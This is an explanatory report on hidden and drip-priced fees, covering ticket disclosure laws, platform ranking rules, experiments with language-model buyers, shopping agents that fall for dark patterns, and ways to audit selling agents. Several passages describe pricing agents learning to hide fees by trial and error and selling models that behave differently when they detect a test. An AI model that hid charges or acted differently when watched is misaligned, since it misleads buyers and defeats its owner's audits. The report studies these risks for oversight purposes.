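A display rule does not limit the fees themselves. California's broader law on hidden fees lets businesses charge what they like, according to the state attorney general's *SB 478* guidance. New York has required all-in ticket prices since August 2022. The industry body NITO (2025) found that fees on tickets in the primary market, where venues and promoters sell them, averaged 28.7% of face value, compared with the 21% that the state's attorney general reported in 2016. The figures are nine years apart, so they cannot show the law's effect, but fees were no lower in 2025, three years after it took effect, than in 2016.

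Companies also disagreed about what the New York law required. The New York State Senate's *NY Sen. Skoufis to Flag AG, Accuses Ticket Vendors of Fee Disclosure Noncompliance* reports that StubHub gave buyers a switch that added an estimate of the fees to the price. Ticketmaster included most fees from the start but added an order processing fee just before payment. It said it could calculate that fee only after the buyer had selected tickets.

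A profit-seeking agent could find the same gap by trial and error. If a rule covers charges per ticket and the agent can also set a charge per order, moving part of the ticket price into the order charge will raise sales. A fixed disclosure format could close this gap by requiring the first price shown to be the total for one ticket, including the order fee. The UK already treats delivery charges in a similar way.

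### Rewarding low prices with visibility

A platform can change what sellers earn from a low price by choosing which sellers to show buyers. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) models sellers offering slightly different products on a single platform. Under the simpler of two rules, the platform shows buyers only the k cheapest of the n sellers, so sellers compete for a place on the page as well as for buyers.

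If the sellers do not collude, this drives their prices down to cost, but buyers have fewer products to choose from. Let μ measure how different the products are. In this model, buyers gain from the rule if

k/n > e^(−markup/μ),

where the markup is the amount by which price would exceed cost without the rule. Competing sellers charge a markup of at least μ, so the right-hand side is never more than e^(−1), or about 0.37. Buyers therefore gain whenever the platform shows more than 37% of the sellers.

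Colluding sellers also lower their prices under the rule, but not enough to make up for the lost variety. The table applies the model's formulas to the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, where each product costs 1 to make.

| Sellers' behaviour | What the platform shows | Price | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | Both products | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Competing | Only the cheaper one | 1.00 | 1.00 |
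| Colluding | Both products | 1.93 | 0.33 |
| Colluding | Only the cheaper one | 1.80 | 0.29 |

Johnson and colleagues then let Q-learning algorithms set the prices. The algorithms sometimes behaved like competitors and sometimes more like a cartel. The rule lowered their prices. It raised consumer surplus by more than 35% in some markets but left buyers worse off in others. It was less likely to help when the algorithms weighted future profits heavily.

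The second rule makes it harder to punish a price cut. A seller that lowers its price keeps its extra visibility in later periods, as long as it does not raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a small margin. To retaliate, a rival has to undercut the seller by more than that margin. Prices fell much further under this rule, even with patient learners, and consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%. The platform's profits could also rise, depending on how it charged sellers.

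These sellers each set a single price that buyers could see, so the experiments do not show how the learners would have used a fee. Applying either rule to the first price shown would reward sellers for fees revealed later, so a platform would have to apply it to the all-in price.

Avoidable charges need a different measure, such as the average amount past customers paid. In the earlier car hire example, the company that hides its fuel charge advertises a car for £41, and 60% of its customers later pay £20 for fuel. A transparent rival charges £53. Ranking by advertised price puts the first company well ahead, but ranking by average amount paid produces a tie, because 41 + 0.6 × 20 = 53. Myopic renters might still choose the £41 car unless the platform also displays the average. This ranking is only a proposal, as Johnson and colleagues did not test one of this kind.

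Platforms that earn more from some products than others may not want to rank by total price. Regulators have pressed them to explain their ranking algorithms, but explanations may not be enough. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that earns more from one of two products and knows which suits each shopper better. If shoppers do not understand the ranking, the platform does best by always putting the profitable product first. Shoppers who understand the ranking can learn something from a product's position, and the platform designs the ranking to account for this.

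Publishing a platform's ranking algorithm helps shoppers when the profitable product has a moderate chance of suiting them. When the chance is low, the platform sometimes first shows the product that suits a shopper less, to encourage them to go on to the profitable one. Shoppers who always buy the first product they see are then worse off than before. Publishing the algorithm therefore does not necessarily help buyers find a low total price.

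### When an assistant compares the prices

If buyers could compare offers perfectly, sellers would have no reason to complicate them. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) proves this for contracts that state all their terms. Rewording a contract without changing what it costs cannot change the choice of a buyer who calculates every total correctly. If the complicated wording costs the seller even slightly more to produce, the plain version is always more profitable.

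Real assistants make mistakes, so Ning tested language-model buyers on subscription contracts. The total cost of a contract is

P = s + T × [b + m + r × max(u − f, 0) − d],

where s is a set-up charge, T the number of months, b the monthly base price, m the seller's markup, u the monthly usage, f the free allowance, r the price of each extra unit, and d a monthly credit for customers who use enough. For example, take a 12-month contract with a set-up charge of $20, a base price of $8 and a markup of $4. A customer who uses 120 units a month gets 100 free, pays 10 cents for each of the others and receives a $3 credit. The monthly bill is 8 + 4 + 2 − 3 = $11, and the total is $152.

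Two sellers each chose a markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to write the contract. They could state the terms directly, put the clauses in a different order, or use annual and per-100-unit figures that the buyer had to convert. The buyer, the small open model Qwen3-8B, could choose either seller or neither, and it worked alone or with one of two aids. With the calculator, it wrote a formula for each contract, and a program computed the totals and picked the better offer. With verified totals, it received the correct cost of both contracts but made the choice itself.

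Ning compared the aids in 48 contract scenarios, with every combination of the sellers' choices. The calculator did better when all combinations counted equally. Ning then identified the stable combinations, in which neither seller could earn more by changing its behaviour, and took the one that was worst for the buyer.

| Buyer's aid | How often the buyer made the best choice | Buyer's surplus in the worst stable outcome |
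|---|---|---|
| None | 57.92% | −1.12 |
| Calculator | 84.00% | 32.92 |
| Verified totals | 68.57% | 53.06 |

The calculator's mistakes were rarer, but sellers could profit from them. Suppose one seller charges a markup of 4 and reorders its clauses. If the buyer uses the calculator, a second seller with the same markup earns 17.73 with direct wording and 28.23 with reordered clauses. If it then drops its markup to zero, its profit falls to 20.40. With verified totals, the second seller earns the most, 34.20, with no markup and direct wording.

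In one scenario, two services were worth 288 and 348 to the buyer and actually cost 166.8 and 288. The model left some charges out of its formulas, so the program, though it did the arithmetic correctly, computed totals of 129 and 162 and chose the second offer. That offer's true surplus was 60, compared with 121.2 for the first.

Letting the model reason for longer did not solve the problem. In 12 of the scenarios, Ning let the unaided model write up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. It made the best choice 86.93% of the time, more often than with a calculator or verified totals. But its surplus in the worst stable outcome was −4.25, compared with 18.14 with the calculator and 32.92 with verified totals.

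The advantage of verified totals over the calculator is uncertain. Ning repeatedly resampled the 48 scenarios and recalculated the stable outcomes each time. In the middle 95% of the samples, surplus under verified totals minus surplus under the calculator ranged from −13.32 to 33.77, so the calculator could be as good for buyers or better. Verified totals did better in a narrower test, in which Ning took the sellers' behaviour from 32 scenarios and applied it unchanged to the other 16. Their lead was 25.51, with an interval from 10.69 to 42.08, but this test leaves out most of the uncertainty about how sellers would behave.

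Ning calculated the stable outcomes from the buyers' choices, so no seller in the study learned anything. The verified totals were free and always correct, and their advantage in the main comparison would disappear if they cost the buyer more than about 20 units per decision. All contract terms were visible to the buyer, so the results concern price complexity and not fees that a seller reveals late. For complicated tariffs, the results support requiring sellers to state the total for a given level of use, although a more capable model might read the contracts accurately enough without it.

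### Assistants that have to get through the checkout

An assistant that buys from a website can encounter manipulative design as well as complicated wording. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested shopping and browsing agents on 700 tasks with avoidable dark patterns, such as a pre-selected premium delivery option. On the 600 tasks that used purpose-built websites, the patterns succeeded 60% to 79% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 31% for people. On versions of the same pages without dark patterns, the agents never ended up with the unwanted outcome.

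The gap between agents and people was smaller for sneaking, the category closest to hidden fees, which included late fees and pre-selected extras. Sneaking worked on GPT-5 in 62.5% of attempts and on people in 54.5%, but obstruction worked on GPT-5 in 95.9% and on people in 44%. Warnings in the prompt and separate models that watched for manipulation did not consistently help. These agents date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but among the models tested, larger ones and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible.

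An assistant can avoid some of these traps without recognising them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of what shopping agents can learn from shops' websites, points out that an agent with a fixed budget can stop if it cannot establish an upper limit on the total price. But people tend to stay with an offer they chose for its low base price, even after they see the full price.

Shopping agents that abandon a purchase when a fee appears late would make such fees less profitable for the online shop. Suppose a share x of its visitors use these agents, which buy at the usual rate from the all-in display and never from the drip display. The drip display then converts 4.5% × (1 − x) of visitors, which is below the all-in display's 4.0% if x is more than one-ninth, or about 11%. Above that share, a bandit algorithm would learn to show the full price, provided it could not tell the agents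 from other visitors. If it could, it might show the full price only to the agents.

Strict agents would also reject some lawful offers. The US rule on tickets and short-term lodging lets sellers leave government charges and shipping out of the advertised total if they disclose them before the buyer agrees to pay. An agent reading a compliant page may therefore be unable to tell whether the purchase fits its budget.

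### Checking what a selling agent does

The simplest check is a test purchase, in which a tester goes through the checkout and compares the first price with the last. This does not require access to the seller's software, and much of the work can be automated. To find real examples for their benchmark, Cuvin and colleagues sent agents through live websites with ordinary goals. A language model flagged possible dark patterns at each step, and people checked them. This produced 100 confirmed cases, 45 of which involved sneaking. The method can find hidden charges, but the collection does not show how many it missed.

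Testers need to shop from several places and look like ordinary customers. In 2019, Airbnb showed the total price of a London home to someone searching from Paris but not to someone searching from New York. A language-model seller may also behave differently if it picks up signs of a test, and some models in Vending-Bench identified their customers as simulated.

An owner can also replay the agent's decisions. Suppose a car hire agent moved its £40 pick-up fee from the advertised price to the desk. The owner gives the agent the same prompt, notes and accounts it had at the time, except that the accounts now show customers leaving when they discover the fee. If the agent now includes the fee in the first price, its earlier choice probably depended on customers not noticing. If it still hides the fee, habit is the more likely explanation. The owner would have to run each version many times,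 because a language model's answers vary, as they did when Zhu and Chang reran their hotel conversations.

Some evidence supports replay as a research method. Tran and Yu used copied markets to find out which models punish a price cut, and Huang and Xiao used a similar method to compare renters who read the terms with renters who don't. Using replay as a routine audit for hidden fees is still a proposal.

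A log of the online shop's display experiments would show what the agent tried and what it learned. It could record each version of the page, the dates it was live, the number of visitors and orders, and any later refunds. After 25,500 visitors to each display, the log should show about 1,148 orders from the drip display and 1,020 from the all-in display. Similar records were central to the FTC's case against Amazon. That case shows that records help establish what happened, but not that keeping them discourages a company from hiding fees.

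The software could also hold any new fee, renamed charge or extra checkout step until a person approves it. The approver would review each design once instead of every page a visitor sees, so even a small shop could manage this. This is also a proposal, and human approval did not prevent the unclear designs at Amazon and StubHub. An approver judged by sales will probably make the same choice as a bandit algorithm.

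Approval is more promising for a fee that a language model adds by default and the owner never wanted. The approver would need to see the advertised price next to the full price and have the authority to refuse, an authority Amazon's design department lacked.
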